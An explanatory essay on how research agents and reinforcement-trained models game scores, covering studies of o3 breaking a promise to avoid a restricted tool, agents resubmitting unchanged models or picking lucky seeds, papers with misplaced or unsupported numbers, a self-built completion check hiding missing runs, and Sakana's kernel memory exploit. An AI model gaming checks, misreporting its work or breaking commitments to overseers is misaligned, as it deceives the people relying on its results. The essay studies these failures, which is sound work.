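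In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could not finish the task without the tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that a late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it trained on any of the documents, so the main effect was that it became more honest once it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

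If research agents behaved this way, an agent that expected somebody to retest its claims in two years might repeat its experiments now, but skip this extra care on claims it expected nobody to revisit. Højmark and colleagues did not test this, because they changed beliefs about what the grader rewards, not when it rewards it.

The measurement seems sound. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whether the team had trained a model to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. A GPT-OSS model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. It is less clear how common the pattern is, because the tests mainly covered coding tasks and vigji did not find the effect in Olmo 3.

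More varied training may not solve the problem. It can remove a narrow shortcut, because a trick that works on one task will fail on others, but a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards will still score well on every task.

Simple arithmetic shows how training on varied tasks could favour reward-seeking. Suppose that each task has a narrow shortcut that starts out 100 times as common as reward-seeking and earns the same reward. Each update multiplies the frequency of a successful strategy by 1.01, relative to strategies that earn nothing. After 1,000 updates on a single task, the shortcut is still 100 times as common as reward-seeking. If the developer instead spreads the 1,000 updates evenly over 100 tasks, each with its own shortcut, each shortcut benefits from only 10 updates, but reward-seeking benefits from all 1,000. Reward-seeking is then about 190 times as common as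 any one shortcut.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. Each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, multiplying the variety of training tasks by roughly the same factor is enough for it to still prevail. The o3 results fit this idea but do not test it, because they come from one training run, with no comparison between more and less varied training. Trait Selection Decomposition, Teun van der Weij and colleagues' framework for measuring training pressures, could help with such a comparison.

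### An experiment that would isolate timing

None of these experiments trains a research agent and follows its claims for months. Most of the tasks are short questions, conversations or pieces of code, and even in the shop experiment the hindsight came within one session.

To isolate timing, researchers could train copies of one agent on the same questions and with the same budget, changing only the evidence behind the reward. The agent might analyse a health survey and report a relationship between two variables. The survey would keep collecting data, so a new sample would be available six months later. The copies would fall into three groups:

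| Group | Basis for the reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary check | The relationship is statistically significant in the original sample |
| Thorough check | Experts find no fault in the original data or in the record of every analysis the agent tried |
| Later evidence | The relationship also appears in the new sample |

All three groups would wait six months before each model update, so that none learned sooner than the others. The difference between the ordinary and thorough groups would show the harm done by a weak check, and the difference between the thorough and later-evidence groups would show what even a very good same-day check misses. If the second difference were small, developers would do better to spend money on more careful checks than on waiting.

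After training, each group would work on new questions without reward. The researchers would then test every claim that passed the ordinary check against data collected over the following year, without knowing which group had made the claim. Testing every claim would avoid the problem of the unknown exposure rate. The researchers would also need to count lasting claims per attempt, since an agent could reduce its collapses by reporting almost nothing.

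The experiment would need about 385 accepted claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between collapse rates of 40% and 50% at the usual significance threshold. If 40% of attempts passed the check, that would take about 960 attempts per group. For a difference between 40% and 60%, about 95 accepted claims per group would be enough. These figures hold only if the claims are independent. Claims from the same trained model are correlated, so each group would need several separate training runs.

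The wait would be the main obstacle. With six months between updates, three years of training would allow only six updates. Each could use thousands of claims, but the agent would have few chances to try a new approach and learn from the result. Researchers could shorten the training by using past questions whose answers are now known, provided the model had not already read those answers. The section on long-horizon evaluation discusses this method. They would still need to follow the final claims for a year.

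## What research agents do when a score decides

Nobody has run an experiment like that yet, so the closest evidence comes from research agents that already work toward a score or a list of conditions. These runs involve search, not training, so they can't show which habits a model would learn if the score were its training reward.

### Nine agents and one number

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The study had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can teach it. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents were nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, which worked in parallel and shared their findings.

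In the main task, a student model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. A teacher model one eighth its size labelled the training examples and made many mistakes. The agents had to find a training method that would let the student do better than its teacher. They never saw the correct labels, but they could send the student's predictions to a server, which returned a score called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

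PGR = (student's result − teacher's result) / (result of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's result)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A method that brings the student to 70% has a PGR of 0.5. If the student ends up worse than its teacher, the PGR is negative.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. In the example, those scores would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents had about 800 working hours in total, far more than the 112 that two people would have had working eight hours a day for a week.

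The score came from examples the student had not trained on, some of them from different sources. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test examples also helped them decide which methods to keep. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made their test set a validation set, which developers use to choose between methods.

As a fairer check, the team tried two of the agents' leading ideas on other tasks, using them to train students that judged whether mathematical answers and computer programs were correct. It adjusted the settings for each task but didn't change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best idea scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human-tuned result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It had worked on the task where the agents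 developed it, but it relied heavily on the student's own guesses before training. These were much less accurate for code, so the idea could fail there without any cheating by the agents.

The team also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the result doesn't show that the 0.97 method fails at scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the larger model's preferences too crudely, since they tried only one simple approach. Still, they conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents worked with.

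The team could produce the evidence for all these checks within a short time. The original score was a weak verifier of the broader claim that an idea was a good way to train a strong model from a weak one, and adding other tasks made the verifier stronger.

### The best of many attempts

Training a model involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which are fixed by a number called the random seed. The same method can score a little higher or lower with a different seed. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many seeds, kept the model that scored best on the test set, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Choosing the highest score each time favoured lucky seeds, even though every score was genuine.

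The size of this effect depends on how much the ideas really differ. Suppose an agent tries 100 ideas whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and chance adds an error to each score with a standard deviation of 2 points. If both follow a bell curve, the winner will appear to be about 5.6 points better than the average idea. On a fresh test, it will be only about 1.1 points better. The share of the lead that lasts is:

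variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of the error)

Here, the share of the winner's lead that lasts is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If the agent averaged eight measurements of every idea, the variance of the error would fall from 4 to 0.5. The winner would then seem only 3.1 points better than average, but 2.0 of those points would last, because the agent would have chosen a better idea.

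Changing only the seed doesn't change a method's true quality, so the winning seed is not evidence for the method. But luck probably explains little of the best idea's score of 0.97, because the idea also scored 0.94 on mathematics, which the agents had not used to select it.

The agents found several other ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some used patterns in the data that happened to correlate with correct answers. The team had not predicted any of these methods, and new ones appeared after it tried to block the old ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Testing on data from other sources did not always expose these methods, because some of the same patterns appeared there.

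Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and still used the same hacks.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines 16 runs of two methods for improving agents over many rounds, in which each round kept the version that seemed best on noisy scores. The study retested every version with eight attempts per task, instead of the one used in the runs. The choices made in individual rounds had been no better than chance, and the recorded gains mostly reflected noise.

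In the calculation above, trying more ideas still helps a little. The winner would truly be about 0.7 points better than average with 10 ideas and 1.1 points better with 100. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes a case where more attempts made the result worse. On a genomics task, language model agents could reach the top of a quick score that stood in for a fuller benchmark. The researchers drew groups of candidates from a pool, picked the one with the best quick score from each group and tested it on the fuller benchmark. As the groups grew, the winner's performance on the fuller benchmark fell, because larger groups were more likely to include a badly flawed candidate that had the highest quick score. In a second pool with no such candidate, performance levelled off.

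Some research agents use test results to choose what to report because their developers built them that way. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers about them. Both use an internal score to decide which of several experiments to report. The researchers found that test results influenced this score, although test data should be reserved for a final measurement.

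The researchers took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results, then reversed the test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and vice versa. A system that followed good practice would choose the same experiment with or without the reversal. Both systems tended to favour high test results, even when the training and validation results were weak.

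Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had trained on the test data. The bias came from the step that chose what to report, so it could arise without any intention to mislead or any habit learned in training. A reader would struggle to notice it, because a paper about the winning experiment need not mention the others. When the researchers used a language model to look for this and other faults, it was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code.

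Newer agents can make the same kind of selection themselves. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes Owen's InnovationEval, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their logs showed they knew they were doing it. When Owen removed the selection that the task did not permit, little of the claimed improvement remained.

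### A follow-up with a better-guarded score

In August 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up with a score that was harder to exploit. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth).

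For each behaviour, the agents worked against three to five public benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A separate program combined these shares using the geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. This kept an agent from winning by doing well on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be 0.

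The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions. Before each run, they had to write a short paper describing their method, and they could not change the paper after seeing the result. This is like registering the plan for a medical trial in advance. One monitoring program checked the code for forbidden data, and another rejected methods whose code did not match the description.

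The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). On another benchmark that the agents never saw, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. Methods also kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, a tool that simulates conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

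When the team let agents work against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. So the breadth of the score seems to have mattered, as the April study had suggested.

However, a method could lose much of its apparent gain on new tests and still beat an untrained model. Chen and colleagues note that the agents' best result in each case came from about 150 scored attempts, so it is biased upwards. They also used the withheld benchmark both to choose which methods to try on larger models and to measure those models. Petri's results are cleaner evidence because the team didn't use them to select anything in these runs.

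The follow-up also included a test closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was working to improve the Petri score, which was also used to measure the 65%. The team did not test whether any of the gains would survive extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, so the method could still fail later in a model's development.

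A monitor reviewed the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The team excluded all 39 attempts, only one of which had reached the top three for its task.

The 2.4% includes only detected cheating, and the monitor was the same model as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because this model's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may differ. Anthropic sells the model it was testing, though it reported the failures in both studies.

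### Papers without a single score

Much research has no number that an agent can simply raise. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, for unanswered questions that followed from their own papers. The questions covered subjects including plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. The scientists also listed the conditions a good answer would have to meet. Nine agents then wrote a paper on each of the 15 questions.

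None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, which compared the paper with the agent's code and records. The text did not match the code in 90 papers, reported numbers contradicted the records in 85, and 68 claimed work the agent had not completed. Many papers had more than one of these faults. The instructions had stated the rules, including that every number must trace back to a log.

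A paper failed if it broke even one rule. Letting each paper break up to a tenth of the rules would have lowered the number of failures only slightly, to 104. Results varied much more from agent to agent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the strict check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none.

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from another company judge 30 of the papers again, it passed twice as many but ranked the developers' agents in the same order. The exact figure of 114 therefore depends on the judge, although many of the papers probably had serious faults.

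Most of the faults were also less blatant than made-up numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims in 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only searched the files for each number would have accepted at least 87% of these misplaced ones.

The agents' records suggest how this happened. Lee and colleagues read 64 of them and found that in 58 the agent had accepted its own work too easily. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four of them off the list that its program used to start the runs. It then built a completion check from the same list, so the check reported that all 41 runs had finished and did not mention the four missing experiments.

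Each agent could return to its paper several times, until it judged the paper complete. No outside score guided this work, so the agent was in effect checking its own paper, and it did so leniently. A better check would have added little time, since judging a paper took about 28 minutes (63 hours for all 135) and writing one took an average of 14 hours.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took a central question from each of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing credit. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results by the standards of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

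The agents did not oversell their findings, though. They began with marketable claims but dropped them and reported negative results when experiments went badly. After reading the logs and code, Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Before the study, seven of 11 collaborators had predicted that an agent would cherry-pick its results.

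A negative claim can also collapse. One agent was looking for a way to detect when new data differs from the data a model was built for. It tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist, though it had about 110 hours left before its original deadline. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

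In a footnote, Kirgis and colleagues report that some collaborators saw settling early on a negative result as similar to reward hacking. The team defines reward hacking more narrowly, as tricking the verifier into giving a high score to a paper with a marketable but unsupported result, and by that definition these agents did not hack. But a cautious negative claim may be easier to get past a reviewer than an ambitious positive one, even when the evidence is just as thin. Si and colleagues' model had moved toward safer ideas for a related reason. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them toward negative results.

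Feedback did not solve the problem. The agents regularly sent drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When one outside reviewing tool was more lenient than the others, both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

This was a small study. The two main runs used the same model, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also ended in an honestly reported negative result, so the pattern is not unique to Claude. But two questions are too few to show how common it is.

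### Why the results differ

How often research agents hack a reward depends partly on how open the task is. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 language models up to 38 tasks, each with a score to reach and no instruction to cheat. The models hacked the reward 2.9% of the time on narrow tasks, which asked for a specific product such as an efficient piece of code, and 30.5% of the time on open-ended research tasks, where they could make claims that left little evidence in the code.

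An open-ended task gives an agent more choices and often lets it run part of its own evaluation. The comparison doesn't separate these two effects. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had even more freedom and reported their failures, but they had no numerical threshold to reach and knew their papers would face a conference-style review. Openness may therefore lead to hacking mainly when the agent can also influence the score that decides whether it succeeds.

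Control over the evaluation depends on which scores the agents see and when, as well as on who owns the computer that calculates them. In the April study, the agents did not control the server, but they could use the scores it returned to pick lucky runs. The August study withheld a whole benchmark, so the agents had no scores from it to learn from. In *Into the Unknown*, a separate judge gave its verdict only after the agents had finished, too late to correct their work.

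The number of attempts also matters, but it can't explain everything. The August agents submitted between 44 and 221 methods for each behaviour, which gave them many chances to score well by luck, yet their methods still beat the untrained models on the withheld benchmarks. The broader score probably helped, but the later study also used a newer model and different tasks, so we can't attribute the result to any single change.

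A score can also be misleading when the agent neither cheats nor picks out lucky runs. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed AI-written code changes that had passed automated tests, and would have rejected about half of them. The estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. Some of the rejected AI changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others only had poor style. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer normally would, and the newest of them dated from 2025. The result shows that reviewers can immediately object to much of the code that passes tests, but for these reasons it doesn't measure how much AI-written code is wrong.

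Any of these patterns could carry over to new models if developers trained them on the results. Wen and colleagues suggest that their agents' detailed logs, including the failures, would be useful for training future agents. If a developer trained a model to imitate the highest-scoring attempts without removing the lucky seeds and the hacks, the model could learn to produce more of them. If the developer instead favoured attempts that held up on new tasks, the model could learn better habits from the same logs. Neither of Anthropic's studies tested these possibilities.

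The follow-up checks in all these studies also came soon after the work, mostly within weeks. They exposed faults that a better verifier could have found at the start, and they reveal little about claims that only years of new evidence can overturn. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) comes a little closer to testing such claims. Coding agents improved a program using one year's data, and the gains shrank by two thirds when the researchers tested it on a later year's data. The highest-scoring runs were also disproportionately likely to have broken the rules.

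A third of the gain survived, so the agents had found a real improvement. The rest may have disappeared because the agents had fitted the program to quirks in the first year's data, or because conditions had changed by the later year. A stricter test on the first year's data could have revealed the overfitting, but only data from another year could show the effect of changed conditions.

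## AI-produced claims that were withdrawn

When a company announces a result publicly, anyone who knows the subject can look for faults in it, as the researchers in those studies did. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and the next day it withdrew three of them.

### One sign error in 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects, and withdrew three preprints a day later (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

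A single sign error led to the withdrawal of all three papers. It invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the papers concerned Weil classes, a topic in geometry connected with the Hodge conjecture. Its file name includes the date September 18, so the error probably went unnoticed for almost three weeks.

OpenAI had warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release. Unformalized results are those without a proof in Lean. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, as noted in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena.

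A complete Lean proof would have caught the error, so the original check missed it because the check was weak, not because it came too early. The withdrawals alone are poor evidence that Lean helps, though, because they trace back to one error, and an error in a randomly chosen paper would have had a 55% chance of being in one without Lean code.

By October 9, OpenAI had also revised 14 other papers, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an AI-written news summary in Chinese. The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and fixed an outdated citation. Including the three withdrawals, OpenAI revised or withdrew 2.4% of the manuscripts within three days. An OpenAI spokesperson called this an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, suspects that readers will find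 more errors. On November 12, Xena still mentioned only three withdrawals.

The number of problems the model attempted also matters, because even a check that misses only 1% of failures can let through many wrong claims when most attempts fail. 金融界 reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. If, for illustration, it solved 350 of them and produced a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the rest, there would be about 37 wrong proofs, and almost one in ten of the announced results would be false.

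Two months earlier, OpenAI had used the stronger check on a smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which the model formalised the argument for every result. In October, the company chose an earlier verification time, publishing many results before their arguments were fully formalised and promising to add more formal proofs later.

This may be partly because some subjects are much harder to formalise. Mathlib, Lean's main library of checked mathematics, lacks several definitions needed for the Hodge conjecture, and one attempt just to state the conjecture took more than 10,000 additional lines. The withdrawn paper on Weil classes is in the same area. If developers formalise the easiest results first, the papers without formal proofs will tend to be those whose errors are hardest for a computer to catch.

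### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes kernels, which are small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia's chips. Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that some of these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the versions in PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models.

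Like AlphaEvolve, the agent kept developing its best-scoring programs, which in this case were the fastest kernels that gave the right output. But the evaluation code had a flaw. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reproduces a statement in which the company admitted that the system "had found a memory exploit" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

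Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains how a similar trick works. KernelBench is the set of tasks Sakana used to test its agent. A kernel can do nothing and still pass if the evaluation code reads its output from memory that already holds the correct answer. Doing nothing takes almost no time, so the kernel also scores very well for speed. A search that keeps the fastest passing kernels will favour this trick once it appears in a candidate.

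Outsiders exposed the problem within days. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, found a subtle bug in the code and noticed that Sakana had run its benchmark twice "with wildly different results", which should have made the team suspicious. Sakana published its own account of the failure the same week. Its chief executive, David Ha, said preliminary results put the true gain nearer "the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That would make the kernels 1.1 to 2 times as fast as the originals.

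The team could have checked the result better at the time by investigating the conflicting measurements or running the fastest kernels in a fresh program, where no earlier answer was left in memory. The size of the claim was another warning. News outlets reported that AI models could be trained up to 100 times faster, but a faster kernel only speeds up its own part of the work. If an operation takes 10% of the training time, making it 100 times faster shortens the whole run by less than 10%.

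Sakana then built a stricter benchmark. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) gives examples of kernels that passed KernelBench's original check with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. More than a year after the announcement, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) still used Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels as a comparison for its own agents. For each of 59 problems, the team chose the fastest kernel that was marked as correct and neither gamed the test nor merely called PyTorch. Without this filtering, the comparison would have included speeds that no legitimate kernel had reached.

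### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and a public website tracks which are still open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced on X that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) explains that the model had found existing answers online. Weil posted the claim over a weekend and had deleted it by the following Wednesday.

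Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website, called the post a "dramatic misrepresentation", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. His website listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, which did not mean that nobody had solved it.

Only the claim that the mathematics was new collapsed. The verifier was the website's label, which was weak because the solutions had already been published. Asking where each answer came from would have been a better check. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, which OpenAI's staff then announced as a set of discoveries, and retraining the model would not have prevented that announcement.

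OpenAI has since solved an Erdős problem that really was open. In May 2026, its model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had expected that number to grow barely faster than n. According to OpenAI, the model constructed sets of points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero, and Will Sawin of Princeton University later showed that δ can be 0.014. But Slashdot carries a mathematician's complaint that the paper did not properly reference closely related earlier ideas, which could make even a correct proof seem more original than it is.

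In the First Proof challenge of early 2026, a borderline case, mathematicians set ten research-level problems for AI systems. OpenAI reported that a model still in training had solved two of them and then, "in our estimation", at least three more. Scientific American described the overall results as lukewarm, although some mathematicians were impressed that AI could solve any. By calling its count an estimate, OpenAI told readers that experts might disagree. An error in an estimate is less serious than an error in a claim stated as certain, and a scoring scheme that penalized both equally would give an agent little reason to report its doubts.

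### What a formal proof settles

Fermat's Last Theorem is the result that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. According to Xena, Anthropic used AI to write out a proof of it in 13 million lines of Lean and asked Buzzard to examine the code.

This check was as quick as the one that missed OpenAI's sign error, but its result will not weaken with time. A new sample of patients may contradict a medical finding, but a Lean proof depends only on its axioms and rules, so anyone can run it again in ten years and get the same result. Rewarding such a proof immediately is therefore safe, but only if the formal statement means what people think it means.

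Xena shows how the statement can be wrong. Somebody might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as a claim about "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would notice that mistake quickly, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a faulty definition of "even" fitted no numbers, the formal version would be true automatically, and a one-line proof would pass. An agent rewarded for every accepted proof could learn to look for definitions like this unless people settled the formal statement in advance.

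People who know Lean can quickly read a statement as short as Fermat's, but other theorems are much harder to check. The company Axiom had an AI system formalise the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of algebraic structures. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them new. When Xena discussed it in November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

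The same gap appears in OpenAI's October release. For about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who saw "Lean code available" might assume that it did.

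OpenAI's newest result, posted in December 2026, is a similar case. It consists of six papers and a Lean proof about four-dimensional spheres. The Lean proof constructs a space with the same topology as the standard sphere but a different smooth structure, meaning a different rule for which functions on it count as smooth. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, so the formal proof settles it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the papers also claim that infinitely many such spaces exist. These broader claims still rest on arguments that people have to read.

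Three technical checks remain once the statement is right. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* recommends looking for extra axioms, because a file can assume what it should prove. The second check is for "sorry", a placeholder that lets the author leave a step unproved. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so both problems are easy to find. The third check is to compile the code, which can require a powerful computer. Buzzard ran out of memory on Anthropic's Fermat proof and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

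Lean itself can contain errors. Xena mentions a recent soundness bug, a fault that can let Lean accept a false proof. If such a bug affected an old proof, people could rerun the proof in a corrected version of Lean without waiting for new data, and shorter proofs would be easier to rerun.

Mathematicians can increasingly check their own proofs by formalising them in Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify a paper. As formalising gets easier, there will be fewer good reasons to give an unformalised proof full reward. But formalising does not help with most science. Nobody can write a Lean proof that a drug works, and the dispute over A-Lab's 2023 compounds was about how to interpret measurements.

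### Famous claims and obscure ones

Outsiders or the companies themselves exposed all three withdrawn claims within about a week, far faster than journals usually retract papers. But these claims came from well-known companies, and experts could test them without a laboratory. Most claims get much less attention, so we can't estimate how often AI-produced claims are wrong from a list of famous failures.

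Suppose companies and laboratories publish 1,000 claims made by research agents, and 10% of both the famous and the obscure claims are wrong. In the first month, readers find 80% of the errors in the famous claims and 2% of the errors in the obscure ones.

| | Famous claims | Obscure claims |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong | 10 | 90 |
| Found to be wrong within a month | 8 | about 2 |
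| Apparent error rate | 8% | 0.2% |

Famous claims would appear 40 times as likely to be wrong as other claims, although the true rates are equal. Across all 1,000 claims, the apparent error rate would be 1% instead of 10%.

Right-censoring also biases the record, because most of these claims are very recent. If errors in October's manuscripts took as long to surface as a typical journal retraction takes, 2.4 years, half would still be hidden in early 2029. The known cases also all involve weak verifiers. There has been little time to overturn claims that can only be refuted by years of new evidence, such as an agent's prediction about a new drug.

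The cases also don't show whether rewards caused the errors. To find out, one would have to compare how often models trained on different rewards make such mistakes. Careful mathematicians also make sign errors, and nothing about OpenAI's mistake suggests that its model had learned to get faulty proofs past a reviewer. The people who announced the result on the Erdős problems had a reason to want good news, but they may have just misread the website's label.

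The Sakana case comes closest to the incentive problem. Kernels that skipped the work scored higher, much as Anthropic's agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. But the Sakana exploit arose during search, so it does not show that training taught the model to cheat. Sakana also called its failure to notice the exploit an oversight. A stricter check during the agent's search or before the company's announcement could have stopped the claim.

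## Retroactive reward: revising the score when later evidence arrives

OpenAI withdrew its three faulty papers within a day, but withdrawing a paper does not change a model that has already earned a training reward for such work. With retroactive reward, the developer would also correct the model by revising the score when later evidence arrives and training on the new score.

### A first guess and later edits

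Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) argues that if a company trains a powerful model on a wide variety of tasks using human feedback, the likely result is an AI takeover. Readers asked what happens when developers learn more about a piece of work after scoring it. In replies collected in *All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*, Cotra describes a procedure in which the developer gives a best-guess reward at once and keeps editing it as more information comes in. The final reward for an hour-long task can reflect what people learned months later, and training doesn't have to stop in the meantime.

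Cotra predicts that developers would revise rewards retroactively by default, because it would make a model more capable and more likely to pass most behavioural safety tests. Cotra does not recommend the practice and explains why it could be dangerous.

In the worked example, the initial reward for each pass could be the share of accepted claims that last. If attempts are split evenly between the two methods, that share is 485 out of 800, or 0.61. The developer later raises the reward to 1 for a claim that lasts and cuts it to 0 for one that collapses. At first, the quick method earns more per attempt, 0.30 against 0.18 for the careful one. Once every collapse is known, the careful method earns more per attempt, 0.285 against 0.20.

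### Records, links and a model that has changed

To edit a reward, the developer must have kept the original episode, meaning the stretch of work that earned it. For the group-based training used for DeepSeek-R1, that includes the other answers in the group, because each advantage depends on all the scores. Take the earlier group of 16 answers, 4 of which passed, and suppose one of the 4 later collapses:

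| Answer | Original advantage | Advantage after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The answer that collapsed | +1.73 | −0.48 |
| The three other passing answers | +1.73 | +2.08 |
| The twelve failing answers | −0.58 | −0.48 |

One edit therefore changes all 16 updates.

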